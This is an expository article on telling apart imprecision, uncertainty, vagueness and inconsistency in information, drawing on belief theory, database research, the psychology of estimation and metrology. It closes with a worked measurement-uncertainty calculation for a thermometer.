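# Telling apart imprecision, uncertainty, vagueness and inconsistency in information

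## The four kinds of imperfection and where they come from

Information is imperfect when it does not single out, with certainty and without contradiction, how things are. Most of the information that people and machines rely on is imperfect. A thermometer shows only whole degrees, a witness is not quite sure of the hour, a colleague describes someone as fairly young, and two files give the same employee different dates of birth. Database designers, statisticians, philosophers, artificial intelligence researchers and measurement specialists have all worked on such defects, often using the same words for different things.

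Four kinds of imperfection are common. Information is imprecise when it is compatible with more than one answer to the question asked. An agent is uncertain when they do not know whether a statement is true, though they may have some degree of confidence in it. A word or concept is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Two or more pieces of information are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. Each kind needs a different remedy. For example, a finer instrument reduces imprecision but does not make a vague word more exact, and resolving a contradiction between two files requires deciding which file to trust.

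Throwing away imperfect information is rarely a good idea. Voorbraak (1998), in a *Book review* of a collection on information systems, considered an employee whose age is between 25 and 40. If a database stores that range instead of leaving the field blank, it can still include the employee in a list of everyone under 50.

### Agents, possible worlds and frames

Much of the vocabulary used here comes from Philippe Smets of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, who worked on theories of belief. Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, starts from an agent, such as a person, program or robot, that has to reason or act with imperfect data. He calls the agent "You", with a capital, a habit he took from the statistician I. J. Good. He assumes that the actual world, the state of affairs that holds, is unique and perfectly well defined, and that the agent can know it only through imperfect data.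 He leaves open the philosophical question of whether reality itself could be imprecise or uncertain.

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the question at hand is concerned. The frame of discernment, or frame, is the list of possible worlds that the agent distinguishes. One way to build a frame is to start from sentences. If there are n basic statements, each either true or false, they give 2ⁿ possible worlds (Naderian, 2022, *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information*). "John is married" and "John is over 40" therefore give four. Smets adds the condition that any two worlds must differ in the truth of at least one sentence of the agent's language, which keeps duplicates out.

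If the question is John's age in completed years, a frame running from 0 to 120 has 121 worlds, and one that also separates the months has 1,452. A frame's granularity is how finely it divides the possibilities, and the right granularity depends on what the agent wants to do. In one of Smets's examples, a host learns that John's wife is Joan or Ann. This information is precise if the host wants to invite married people, but imprecise if he wants to seat John's wife on his right at dinner.

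Once the frame Ω is in place, the agent can ask which worlds in Ω are compatible with everything it has been told or has observed. These worlds form the set A.

- If A contains exactly one world, the information is precise. It is perfect if the agent is also certain of it.
- If A contains several worlds, the information is imprecise.
- If A is empty, the information is inconsistent.

The number of worlds compatible with the data measures only precision by itself. Smets treats a single compatible world as the case where data are both precise and certain, but his own examples show that people often give one exact figure and doubt it.

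The same count connects imprecision with inconsistency. Suppose a personnel file gives John's age as between 37 and 43, and a former classmate says it is between 41 and 50. Only 41, 42 and 43 fit both, so the agent has a narrower range than either source gave. If the classmate's range had started at 45, no age would fit both, and the two statements would be inconsistent even though each is only imprecise on its own.

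### Four statements about John's age

Amihai Motro, a database researcher at George Mason University, illustrated the kinds with short sentences about a man called John. The list appears in nearly identical words in two later works on databases, *Data Modeling Dealing With Uncertainty in Fuzzy Logic* by Urrutia, Galindo and colleagues, and *State of the Art in Fuzzy Database Modeling* by Piattini, Urrutia and Galindo (2006).

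Motro's main example of imprecision is that John may be between 37 and 43 years old, which leaves seven of the 121 worlds. ("John is between 37 and 43" is a cleaner example, because "may" adds doubt.) Motro also counts three other forms as imprecision: a disjunction, "John is 34 or 43", which leaves two worlds; a negation, "John is not 37", which leaves 120; and an unknown value, which leaves all of them. Imprecision therefore ranges from a nearly exact answer to no information.

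"John may be 38" illustrates uncertainty. It gives a precise answer, since it names only one age. But read literally, it excludes no age, so counting the possible worlds it allows doesn't help explain it. The sentence expresses the speaker's attitude to one particular answer. The French researcher Didier Dubois likewise defines an agent as uncertain about a proposition if the agent does not know its truth value. The attitude may include a number, as in Voorbraak's example of a database that gives an employee's age as 35 with a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smets distinguishes imprecision from uncertainty by treating the first as essentially a property of the data and the second as a property of the agent.

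"John is in his early years" is vague because "early years" has no exact meaning. Even someone with John's birth certificate could be unsure whether 29 counts as early. If 29 is a borderline case, it is unclear whether the world in which John is 29 fits the statement, so the set A has no definite boundary. According to Motro's list, vagueness becomes imprecision once somebody defines the phrase. If the company's rules define "early years" as under 30, the statement leaves thirty possible worlds, one for each age from 0 to 29, and the agent can treat it like any other range.

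Inconsistency is the simplest of the four. An example is "John is 37 and 43." John cannot be both ages at once in any world, so A is empty. Both published lists give a longer sentence, "John is 37 and 43 years old, or he is 35 years old", and class it as a special case of disjunction. That sentence is a poor example of inconsistency because, in ordinary logic, an "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is. The first half is impossible, so the sentence reduces to "John is 35", which is consistent and precise.

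A single remark can also have several defects at once. "I think John is in his early forties" is vague because "early forties" has no sharp boundary, imprecise because the phrase would cover several ages even if sharply defined, and uncertain because the speaker expresses doubt with "I think".

### Precise, certain and true

Falsehood is distinct from all four defects. Smets gives the example of someone who says, "I am sure John has three children", when John has two. The statement is precise and the speaker is certain, but the statement is false. Smets therefore separates belief from knowledge, and says that uncertainty concerns only beliefs. An agent who is certain of a statement is entitled to say "I believe it", but is entitled to say "I know it" only if the statement is also true in the actual world, which the agent's certainty does not guarantee.

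Imperfect information can still be true. The statement that John is between 37 and 43 is true if he is 40 and false if he is 50, and a hesitant guess may be right. Inconsistency is more closely tied to error. If one file gives John's age as 37 and another gives it as 43, an agent can tell without knowing his real age that at least one file is wrong, but not which one. If he is 40, both are wrong.

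Some authors count error as a kind of imperfection. Voorbraak's review lists three basic kinds (error, imprecision and uncertainty) and places inconsistent information under error. *Conceptual Models of Error and Uncertainty* (Couclelis, 2020), an overview for specialists in geographic information, explains why error does not fit well with the other kinds. Error is more objective than uncertainty because, roughly speaking, something is either correct or not, while uncertainty depends on the context and on someone's knowledge and interests. A location error in a navigation system has the same effect on every driver who follows the system, whereas a database that is good enough for one user may be practically useless to another.

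An agent cannot take account of a particular error it has not noticed, but if it knows the error rate, it can treat each item as uncertain. Voorbraak mentions a database in which 5% of employees' addresses are wrong. A user who knows that figure, and knows nothing special about the address on the screen, can reasonably be 95% confident that the address is correct.

### What produces each kind in a perceiving agent

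Naderian asks how these defects arise in an agent that learns about the world through sensors, such as a robot or a human being. Imprecision comes from limited resolution, because temperature, colour and size have more values than any sensor can tell apart. A thermometer that displays whole degrees shows 21 for everything from about 20.5 to 21.5, so even a correct reading gives only a range of possible temperatures. Naderian suggests that mental processes, being discrete, may have the same effect when the agent sorts what it has sensed.

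Uncertainty comes from measurement errors and noise. Because of these, the proposition an agent ends up with may differ from the fact that caused it, and an agent who knows this cannot be sure the proposition is true. Naderian allows for a second source, indeterminism in the world itself rather than limits on what the agent can find out.

Vagueness comes from language. Naderian calls it "the lingual counterpart of imprecision", meaning that an agent whose perceptions are coarse describes them in coarse words. This explains some vagueness, but people also use vague words about things they have measured exactly. The engineer Jim Baldwin drew a better distinction, between missing data and incomplete definitions, in Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a set of commentaries from the late 1980s. Further evidence could settle whether a man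 on trial committed a given crime, but if the crime itself is not well defined, the question may stay open however much evidence there is. On Baldwin's account, the world is continuous while human concepts are discrete, so the two never fit completely, and better sensors would not change that.

Inconsistency arises from conflicting readings. Sometimes the conflict is obvious, as when one sensor reports a door open and another reports it shut. Naderian notes that it can also stay hidden in numerical values until the agent computes with them. For example, a robot might measure 2 metres from a chair to a table, 3 metres from the table to a door, and 6 metres from the chair to the door. Each distance is plausible on its own, but the first two mean that the chair and door can be at most 5 metres apart. Dubois adds that, as a rule of thumb, inconsistency becomes more likely as the number of sources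 grows.

Sensor error can cause both uncertainty and inconsistency. If an agent has one faulty range finder, its reading is uncertain. If it adds a second with a different fault, the two readings contradict each other. Because the same cause can produce different kinds of imperfection, the agent has to examine the information as well as the equipment to tell which kind it has.

### Where the classifications disagree

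Introducing these commentaries, Clark concluded that several contributors had proposed partial classifications and that no consensus had emerged. One reason is that the same kind of imperfection went by different names. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory (a mathematics of sets without sharp edges), gave "Mary was born in March" as an example of what he called granularity, and Hamid Berenji gave "Mary is a teenager" as an example of ambiguity. The first statement leaves 31 possible dates and the second leaves seven possible ages. Both ranges have sharp limits, so both are cases of imprecision by Motro's definitions.

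"Uncertainty" is the most overused of these terms. Motro's classification reserves it for one kind of imperfection, but Smets and Motro (1993), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Uncertainty Management in Information Systems*, use it for the whole field, and Couclelis reports the same broad use among geographers. Motro's earlier general term was "imprecision". *Accommodating Imprecision in Database Systems*, which Motro published in December 1990, applies it to sets of candidate values, missing values, probabilities and fuzzy descriptions. The titles in Motro's *Publications by Subject* show the change in terminology. The 1992 workshop paper "Sources of Uncertainty in Information Systems" became the 1996 book chapter "Sources of Uncertainty, Imprecision and Inconsistency in Information Systems".

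The psychologist Michael Smithson classified ignorance rather than information. In the 1989 taxonomy that Smithson summarises in *Ignorance*, one branch of ignorance is error, which covers both wrong beliefs and missing knowledge. Error includes incompleteness, which in turn includes absence and uncertainty. The three varieties of uncertainty are probability, ambiguity and vagueness. Smithson's example of vagueness is a friend who spent "30 to 40 minutes" preparing a meal, but this is a range with sharp ends, which Motro calls imprecision. Smithson later added conflict to the taxonomy, and reports that people often regard conflicting information as worse than other unknowns, especially when experts disagree.

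Unlike Motro, Smets places vagueness under imprecision, together with fuzziness, because a set with sharp edges and a set with blurred edges both limit where the actual world may lie. Smets also reports Zadeh's use of "vague" to mean ambiguous. In this sense, an appointment for "4:00 p.m. or 5:00 p.m." is vague, while one for "about 5:00 p.m." is fuzzy.

In *Current approaches to handling imperfect information in data and knowledge bases* (1996), Simon Parsons, a computer scientist in London, surveyed the methods available for databases and reasoning systems. The survey opens with its own classification. Parsons's scheme from those years has five categories: incomplete, imprecise, vague, uncertain and inconsistent information.

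| Classification | Is vagueness a form of imprecision? | What "uncertainty" names | Incompleteness and ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motro, as listed by Urrutia and colleagues | Only once someone has defined the vague term | One kind | Missing values are imprecision; ambiguity is a fifth kind |
| Parsons | No | One kind | Incompleteness is a separate kind; ambiguity is not |
| Smithson | The word "vagueness" itself means a range | A group: probability, ambiguity, vagueness | Incompleteness contains uncertainty, which contains ambiguity |
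| Smets | Yes | One kind, belonging to the agent | Both fall under imprecision |
| Naderian | It is imprecision put into words | One kind of eight | Incomplete data and incomplete reasoning are separate kinds; ambiguity goes with dependence on context |

Some of this is only a matter of labels. A missing age, for example, is imprecision at its widest, because all 121 possible worlds are still open. But a missing value can also mean that no value exists. Databases mark missing values with a special entry, the null, and Parsons (1999), in an *Addendum* to the survey, notes that a standards committee's 1975 report already listed fourteen ways of interpreting it, including "unknown" and "nonexistent". If the field for the name of John's wife is empty because John is unmarried, no name on the list is right, and the problem is that the frame did not allow for him having no wife.

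Ambiguity can usually be treated as imprecision too. Motro's example is a table of salaries that does not make clear whether the figures are annual or monthly. Each reading is exact, so the agent can treat the two as possible worlds, as with any other imprecision, but only if it notices the second reading. Vagueness is harder to treat this way. As the example of John's birth certificate showed, the full facts about his age would settle whether he is between 37 and 43, but they might not settle whether he is in his early years. That is a good reason to keep vagueness separate from imprecision, even though both leave an agent without a single clear answer.

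Incomplete reasoning, as Naderian describes it, is different in that the agent has all the facts it needs but fails to draw the conclusion, either because the reasoning takes too long or because its rules of inference cannot derive it. Naderian suggests two remedies, which are increasing the agent's processing capabilities and having it gather more information as it goes along.

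## Telling imprecision from uncertainty

Smets separates imprecision from uncertainty with two statements: "John has at least two children and I am sure about it" and "John has three children but I am not sure about it." In Smets's terms, the first is imprecise but certain, because John could have two, three or seven children, but the speaker is sure he has at least two. The second is precise but uncertain, because it gives an exact number that the speaker is not sure about.

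Reducing imprecision usually takes different information from reducing uncertainty. If the first speaker learns that John has fewer than four children, only two and three remain possible. If the second speaker learns that the friend who told them about John is usually reliable, they can be more confident in the same number.

In Smets's view, imprecision belongs to the data and uncertainty to the agent. Suppose a school's file says that John has at least two children. Every reader gets the same possible answers: two, three, four and so on. But a new clerk may trust the entry completely, while a colleague who knows that the school rarely updates its files may doubt it.

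The division is not strict, since Smets says later in the same chapter that uncertainty depends on both the data and the agent, and that precision is relative to the agent's needs. The example fits his claim about uncertainty, because the colleague's doubt rests on a fact about the files. It is safer to treat the division as a guide to where to look. One can judge how imprecise a statement is from its content and the question, and how uncertain it is by asking somebody how far they trust it.

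### A procedure in three steps

Smets's distinctions suggest a way to diagnose a statement.

1. Fix the question and decide which answers count as different. This sets the granularity.
2. List the answers that the statement allows, taking it at face value and ignoring any expression of doubt. More than one answer means that the statement is imprecise for this question.
3. Ask separately how confident the agent is that the true answer is on the list.

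Step 2 leaves doubt out for the same reason that counting possible worlds did not help with "John may be 38". A speaker who is unsure that John has three children has not ruled out two or four, so a list of every number still possible would not show that the speaker said three.

Smets's example for step 1 is "Sue is born in 1914". He counts this as precise for someone who wants Sue's age in years, and imprecise for someone who wants to know when her next birthday is, since 365 dates remain. (Strictly, a birth year leaves two possible ages on most days. On 27 July 1999, the date on Smets's manuscript, a woman born in 1914 was either 84 or 85.)

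If a host knows only that John's wife is Joan or Ann, his information can be precise for one question and imprecise for another. A question sorts the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and a statement is precise for that question if all the worlds it allows fall into one group. The world where the wife is Joan and the world where she is Ann fall into one group for the guest list but two for the seating plan. The host's confidence can also differ between questions. He may be completely sure that John is married but only slightly inclined to think that the wife is Joan.

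| Statement | Question | Answers allowed | Speaker's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John has at least two children | How many children does he have? | 2, 3, 4 and so on | Sure |
| John has at least two children | Does he have any children? | Yes | Sure |
| John has three children | How many children does he have? | 3 | Not sure |
| Sue was born in 1914 | In which year was she born? | 1914 | Not stated |
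| Sue was born in 1914 | On which date is her birthday? | 365 dates | Not stated |

The last two rows are typical of files and instruments, which often give an answer without a confidence level. The agent then has to estimate it from something else, such as the source's past errors.

### Why precision costs confidence

Smets observes that the more imprecise a statement is, the more certain it often is, and vice versa. Every world in which John has three children is also one in which he has at least two, so it makes no sense to be more confident that he has three than that he has at least two. Dubois and Prade (2018), in *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, list this among the basic properties of any measure of confidence g: if the set A is contained in the set B, then g(A) ≤ g(B).

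A speaker can therefore make a statement more certain by making it less precise, and vice versa. Suppose the second speaker is 60% confident that John has three children, 25% confident that he has two and 10% confident that he has four. They can say "three" with 60% confidence or "two to four" with 95% confidence. "John has zero or more children" is completely certain, but it's useless because it doesn't narrow down the number.

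The rule holds for one agent with fixed evidence, but it can fail across different people or questions. In the five experiments of *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*, participants answered general-knowledge questions with ranges. As the trade-off would suggest, people who gave narrower ranges included the correct answer less often. However, questions that received narrower ranges had the correct answer included more often, probably because people give narrow ranges on questions they know a lot about.

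### How people weigh accuracy against informativeness

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied which side of this trade-off people favour. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one item from the third study. Respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", along with the correct number, 159, and said which estimate was better. Only the second range contains 159, but 90% of respondents chose the first.

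Yaniv and Foster explain such choices with a model that adds two penalties. One is for inaccuracy, measured as |t − m| / g, where t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The other grows with the width. In the United Nations item, the inaccuracy is 14/10, or 1.4, for the narrow range and 16/250, or about 0.06, for the wide one. The model predicts the majority's choice of the narrow range if people penalize the extra width by more than the difference in inaccuracy, which is about 1.3.

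Yaniv and Foster had tried the same idea earlier with a small role play in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990). Respondents imagined being a senator who had asked two aides how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. One aide said $20 to 40 billion, the other said $18 to 20 billion, and the correct figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents then chose which aide they would rather consult in future. Across such pairs, the model predicted their preferences.

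In some of these items, people may have preferred the narrow range because its midpoint was closer to the truth, not because it was more informative. This problem is clearest in another item from 1995. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, report that 90% preferred "730–780" to "700–1500" as an estimate of the air distance from Chicago to New York, which was 713 miles. The midpoint of the narrow range is 42 miles off, and that of the wide range 387. Someone who cared nothing about informativeness and took the middle of each range as its best guess would have made the same choice. The education item has the same problem. The United Nations item is a better test because its two midpoints are off by nearly the same amount, 14 and 16 countries.

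Teigen and colleagues also point out that Yaniv and Foster asked about preference rather than accuracy. In their own first experiment, 250 people read that one geologist had predicted a lava flow of 25 to 35 km and another had predicted 5 to 55 km. When the flow turned out to be 45 km, participants rated the wide forecast 5.3 for correctness on a seven-point scale and the narrow one 3.2. So people give credit for a range that contains the truth when asked how correct it was, though they may still prefer the near miss as advice.

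### Ranges that are too narrow

Speakers also seem to favour informativeness. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of students. The first group, of 44, could choose how finely to answer, for example by marking a century, a decade or a single year for the first transatlantic flight. Their answers contained the truth 55% of the time. The second group, of 43, had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, and these contained the truth only 43% of the time. The third group gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and the resulting ranges contained the truth 45% of the time.

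Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other two methods. The median student in the second group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. For example, if that student had estimated the US population at 200 to 260 million, the widened range would have started below zero.

Wider ranges still went with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups (after a logarithmic transformation). Yaniv and Foster suggest that a listener should treat a range's width as a sign of how far off the speaker is likely to be. A person who dates an event to within a decade is often wrong by ten or twenty years, but seldom by a hundred.

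The reason the ranges are so narrow is less clear. Yaniv and Foster attribute this to the norms of conversation, which discourage answers too broad to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found some support for this explanation. People with full control over the precision of their answers often accepted lower confidence to stay informative, especially when they knew little. But people may also overestimate what they know. The student who ignores an instruction to be 95% sure could be doing either. According to one reply in the discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, most such studies give participants little reason to provide well-calibrated ranges, and a habit of balancing accuracy against informativeness might persist even if they did. That is plausible, but it would not make the ranges any more reliable.

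Ranges that are too narrow are also hard to correct. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, notes that someone who knows about the problem may already have widened their range, so widening it further could make it too wide. It proposes deliberately starting with the procedure that gives too narrow a range, then widening the result.

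Listeners often infer confidence from precision. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it is given in finer units. In the lava experiment, 88% thought that the geologist with the narrower range conveyed more certainty. But when Teigen and colleagues stated the probabilities in a second experiment, 50% for a flood reaching 4 to 7 km and 90% for one reaching 2 to 9 km, 87% thought that the geologist with the wider range conveyed more certainty.

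This is a good reason to report the range and the confidence separately, and doing so need not make the speaker less influential. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could follow an adviser's best guess or keep their own. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the adviser when the guess came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

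### Is imprecision just a kind of uncertainty?

Someone who is sure only that John has at least two children does not know whether he has exactly three. An agent who knows only that the actual world lies in a set A is uncertain about every statement that is true in some worlds of A and false in others. One could therefore argue that imprecision is a special case of uncertainty, in which the agent is sure of A but has no opinion about which world in A is the actual one.

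Smets accepts that this works in some theories. Possibility theory and belief functions, two alternatives to ordinary probability, can both express "all I know is that the answer lies in A". He objects that a single probability function cannot, so he keeps imprecision and uncertainty apart.

The argument is that a probability function can represent the agent's certainty by giving A a probability of 1, but must also divide that 1 among the worlds in A. The agent has no reason to favour some worlds over others, so the division must be equal. This follows the principle of insufficient reason, also known as the principle of indifference, which is to treat alternatives as equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. Smets calls the principle "a very dangerous tool", because the result depends on how the agent happened to divide up the possibilities.

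His own sentence about John illustrates this. "At least two children" has no upper limit, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, so the agent has to choose a cap. With a cap of ten children, there are nine possible answers, and the probability of "exactly two" is 1/9. With a cap of fifteen, it is 1/14. If the frame contains only "two" and "more than two", it is 1/2, although the speaker has provided the same information in all three cases.

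*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) gives an example in which using a probability of 1/2 to represent ignorance leads to absurdity. An agent who knows nothing about a horse race has no reason to favour "horse 4 will win" over its denial, so the agent gives it a probability of 1/2, and does the same for "a horse with an even number will win". But horse 4 has an even number, so the probability that another even-numbered horse wins is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The agent is therefore certain that horses 2, 6 and 8 will lose, despite knowing nothing about the race.

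### The cube factory

A puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggests that choosing a detailed frame is not enough to avoid such trouble. In the version in Wolfgang Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and so with volumes between 0 and 8 cm³. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

- If the agent spreads probability evenly over side length, the answer is 1/2, because 1 is half of 2.
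- If the agent spreads it evenly over volume, the answer is 1/8, because a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cm³, out of a possible 8.

An even spread of probability over the area of one face, which lies between 0 and 4 cm², would give a probability of 1/4 that the side is at most 1 cm. Side, area and volume are equally detailed descriptions, since anyone who knows the side can work out the other two. But an even spread over side length puts half of the probability on the smallest eighth of the range of volumes. An agent who claims to know nothing about the side, and expresses this with an even spread, has therefore taken a definite view about the volume.

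A plain set does not have this problem, because "the side is between 0 and 2 cm" and "the volume is between 0 and 8 cm³" allow exactly the same cubes. On either description, all the agent can say is that a side of at most 1 cm is possible but not certain.

### The Bayesian replies

Bayesians, who represent all degrees of confidence as probabilities and revise them in the light of evidence, have several answers.

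One option is to use equal probabilities only where there is a real symmetry. John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that dice makers ensure that each die is a perfect cube, and players roll it vigorously, so each face has the same chance. Equal probabilities are sound here because we know how dice work. We lack that kind of knowledge in the cube factory, where nobody has said whether the machine varies the side or the volume.

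A more ambitious version is to find a distribution that gives the same answer on every description. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the side does this for side, area and volume, because the logarithm of the volume is three times that of the side. If the cubes had sides between 0.5 and 2 cm, the probability of a side of at most 1 cm would be 1/2 on all three descriptions. In the original puzzle, however, the sides go down to 0, so their logarithms have no lower limit and probability can't be spread evenly over them. The method also needs an argument for why these descriptions, and no others, should agree.

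Another reply is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits what the agent knows. It is useful when the agent knows something beyond the list of options, such as an average. But if the agent knows only that the answer is one of n options, the principle gives each a probability of 1/n, so the probabilities still depend on the choice of frame. In the horse race, its supporters would first find out how many horses are running. Dubois and Prade think this works for dice but is often impossible for someone building a knowledge base, who may not know all the alternatives. One can add an option for "all other possibilities", but there is little reason to give it the same probability as each named option.

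Dubois and Prade also object that equal probabilities hide the difference between ignorance and randomness. Someone may give heads a probability of 1/2 because they know nothing about a coin, or because half of a million tosses came up heads. More tosses would improve the estimate in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

The best Bayesian reply is to state an explicit prior, a probability distribution that sums up what the agent believed before the new evidence. This distinguishes the two agents in the coin example. An agent who knows nothing about the coin can spread probability evenly over all its possible biases, while the agent who has seen a million tosses concentrates it near 1/2. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, but after ten heads in a row, the first agent raises this to 11/12 and the second barely changes it. Smets worries that probabilities about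 probabilities lead to an infinite regress, but a coin's bias is arguably a physical feature like its weight, so the regress need not start here.

Explicit priors help less with the cubes. An agent who cannot choose between side and volume could give each description equal weight, which makes the answer 5/16, halfway between 1/2 and 1/8. Adding face area as a third description changes the answer to 7/24, so the agent still has to make an arbitrary choice about which descriptions to include.

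A Bayesian can fairly say that such complete ignorance is rare. Most people who hear that John has at least two children know something about family sizes, and would think two far more probable than nine. Someone who knows that the factory makes containers to order has a reason to think in terms of volume. In these cases a single probability function may describe the person's opinion well.

A set of probabilities would still be a poor description of what the agent heard. Two people with different priors can read the entry "at least two children" in the school's file and arrive at different probabilities, neither of which is in the file. If the first reader replaced the entry with their own probabilities, the second could no longer tell which part came from the school. In *Representing partial ignorance*, Dubois, Prade and Smets (1996) similarly object that some reasoning, such as revising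 beliefs when new information comes in, happens before there is any decision to make. They are answering the Bayesian argument that uncertainty should take the form of probabilities because it always serves decisions.

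## Stating what a measurement leaves open

Smets objected to replacing a set of possible answers with a single probability function. In metrology, the science of measurement, this is routine. When a laboratory knows only that a value lies between two limits, the standard procedure is to treat every value between them as equally probable. This works well for some errors and badly for others, mostly depending on whether the errors have a common cause.

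Two documents from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, set the rules for stating measurement uncertainty. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), or VIM, defines the terms. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle as the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, explains how to calculate and report an uncertainty.

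Both documents are changing slowly. The ballot on the draft fourth edition of the VIM, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. The GUM received an amendment in 2026, its first in thirty years according to Bich and Pennecchi (2025), *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*. The amendment concerns nonlinear models, so the rules for simple sums and averages are unchanged.

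### What the terms mean

The quantity that somebody intends to measure is the measurand, for example the temperature of the water in a bath.

**Resolution** is the smallest change in the quantity being measured that produces a perceptible change in the reading. Coarse resolution makes a reading imprecise, as with a thermometer that displays only whole degrees.

**Repeatability** is how closely repeated readings agree when the same operator uses the same instrument and procedure on the same thing over a short time. Metrologists class it as a kind of precision, but it mainly concerns uncertainty, because scatter in the readings leaves the observer unsure how far off any one of them is. The calculation is the same whether the scatter comes from real randomness or from unrecorded causes. Coarse resolution can make repeatability look better than it is. For example, the whole-degree thermometer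 will show 21 every time in water at about 21.3 °C.

**Trueness** is the closeness between a reference value and the average of an infinite number of repeated readings. According to JCGM's entry on measurement trueness, it is inversely related to systematic error and unrelated to random error. A thermometer that always reads 0.2 °C too high has poor trueness, even if its readings agree closely with one another.

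**Error** is the measured value minus a reference value. Like falsehood, it is not one of the four kinds of imperfection. If the technician knew the error exactly, they could subtract it and have a perfect reading. Usually they know it only roughly, so they remain uncertain. The draft fourth edition defines error, accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, with true values as a special case, to accommodate people who disagree about whether to speak of true values.

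The VIM's third edition defines **measurement uncertainty** as a non-negative parameter that describes the spread of the values attributed to the measurand, given the information used. This single number covers both imprecision from the display and uncertainty from scatter.

Measurements can be vague or otherwise unclear because of how the measurand, the quantity to be measured, is described. The GUM points out that measuring the length of a metre-long steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the bar's temperature and pressure. Steel expands by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for each degree, so without a stated temperature "the length of the bar" could mean many lengths. The VIM calls the resulting component of measurement uncertainty "definitional uncertainty", though for the bar it is imprecision, which a fuller description removes. "The temperature of the room" may also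 be vague, if it is unclear whether the draughty space by the door counts as part of the room.

Measurements are inconsistent less often than they appear to be. Metrologists treat readings of 21.2 and 21.4 °C as measurements of the same temperature with different errors, though the readings would contradict each other if both were taken as exact. Measurements disagree more seriously only when they differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

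### A doubt or a number?

Metrologists have recently argued about what "uncertainty" should mean. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to a planned new series of GUM documents, described measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after measuring. A similar definition was a candidate for the new VIM. In the talk *Measurement uncertainty* (2025), Bich, the head of the GUM working group, argued that the old definition is too close to the definition of standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing uncertainty, and too narrow for modern methods such as Bayesian inference and AI.

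Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), who are members of the VIM working group, objected in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that the change would turn a mathematical entity into a psychological one. An uncertainty budget, which lists the contributions to an uncertainty, would become a list of doubts, which metrologists are unlikely to want. They also objected that the 2023 wording assumes a single true value, when most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty. They agreed that the old definition is too narrow, but preferred to generalise it.

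About 900 people attended a webinar on the question in July 2025. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two thirds of the 450 who answered a poll favoured the new definition, but half of the respondents wanted more justification before forming an opinion. The working group then kept the old definition in the draft.

The two definitions describe things that can coexist, since a person can have a doubt and summarise it with a number. The reader of a measurement report can't tell from either definition how much of the number comes from imprecision, and needs to see the calculation to find out.

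### A thermometer reading, step by step

Laboratory guides, such as UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty and Confidence in Measurement* (2022), turn the GUM's method into a step-by-step procedure. Suppose a technician measures the temperature of a water bath with a thermometer that displays tenths of a degree.

1. **Scatter.** Ten readings come out as 21.3, 21.4, 21.2, 21.3, 21.5, 21.3, 21.4, 21.2, 21.3 and 21.4 °C. Their average is 21.33 °C and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.095 °C. The average of ten readings is steadier than a single reading, so the technician divides by √10 to get 0.030 °C.
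2. **Display resolution.** The display moves in steps of 0.1 °C, so rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.05 °C either way. The GUM converts this to 0.05/√3, or 0.029 °C.
3. **Calibration.** The thermometer's certificate states that it reads 0.20 °C too high, give or take 0.10 °C with a coverage factor of 2. The technician subtracts 0.20 from the average, which leaves 21.13 °C, and divides 0.10 by 2 to get 0.050 °C.
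4. **Combined uncertainty.** Each of the three results is a standard uncertainty, meaning an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. If the effects are independent, their squares add up: √(0.030² + 0.029² + 0.050²) = 0.065 °C.
5. **Expanded uncertainty.** The technician multiplies by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get a range that should contain the temperature about 95% of the time. The report then reads 21.13 °C ± 0.13 °C, with a coverage factor of 2.

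The breakdown helps in deciding what to improve. Taking a hundred readings instead of ten, with the same spread, would reduce the final figure only from 0.13 to 0.12 °C. Halving the calibration uncertainty would reduce it to 0.10 °C.

Step 2 matters little in this case, and the scatter already reflects some of the rounding because the readings cover several display steps. This step matters much more for a thermometer that displays whole degrees. Ten readings of 21 °C have no scatter, but rounding alone contributes an uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29 °C. The GUM warns that identical readings do not mean zero uncertainty, because a range of inputs would have produced the same display.

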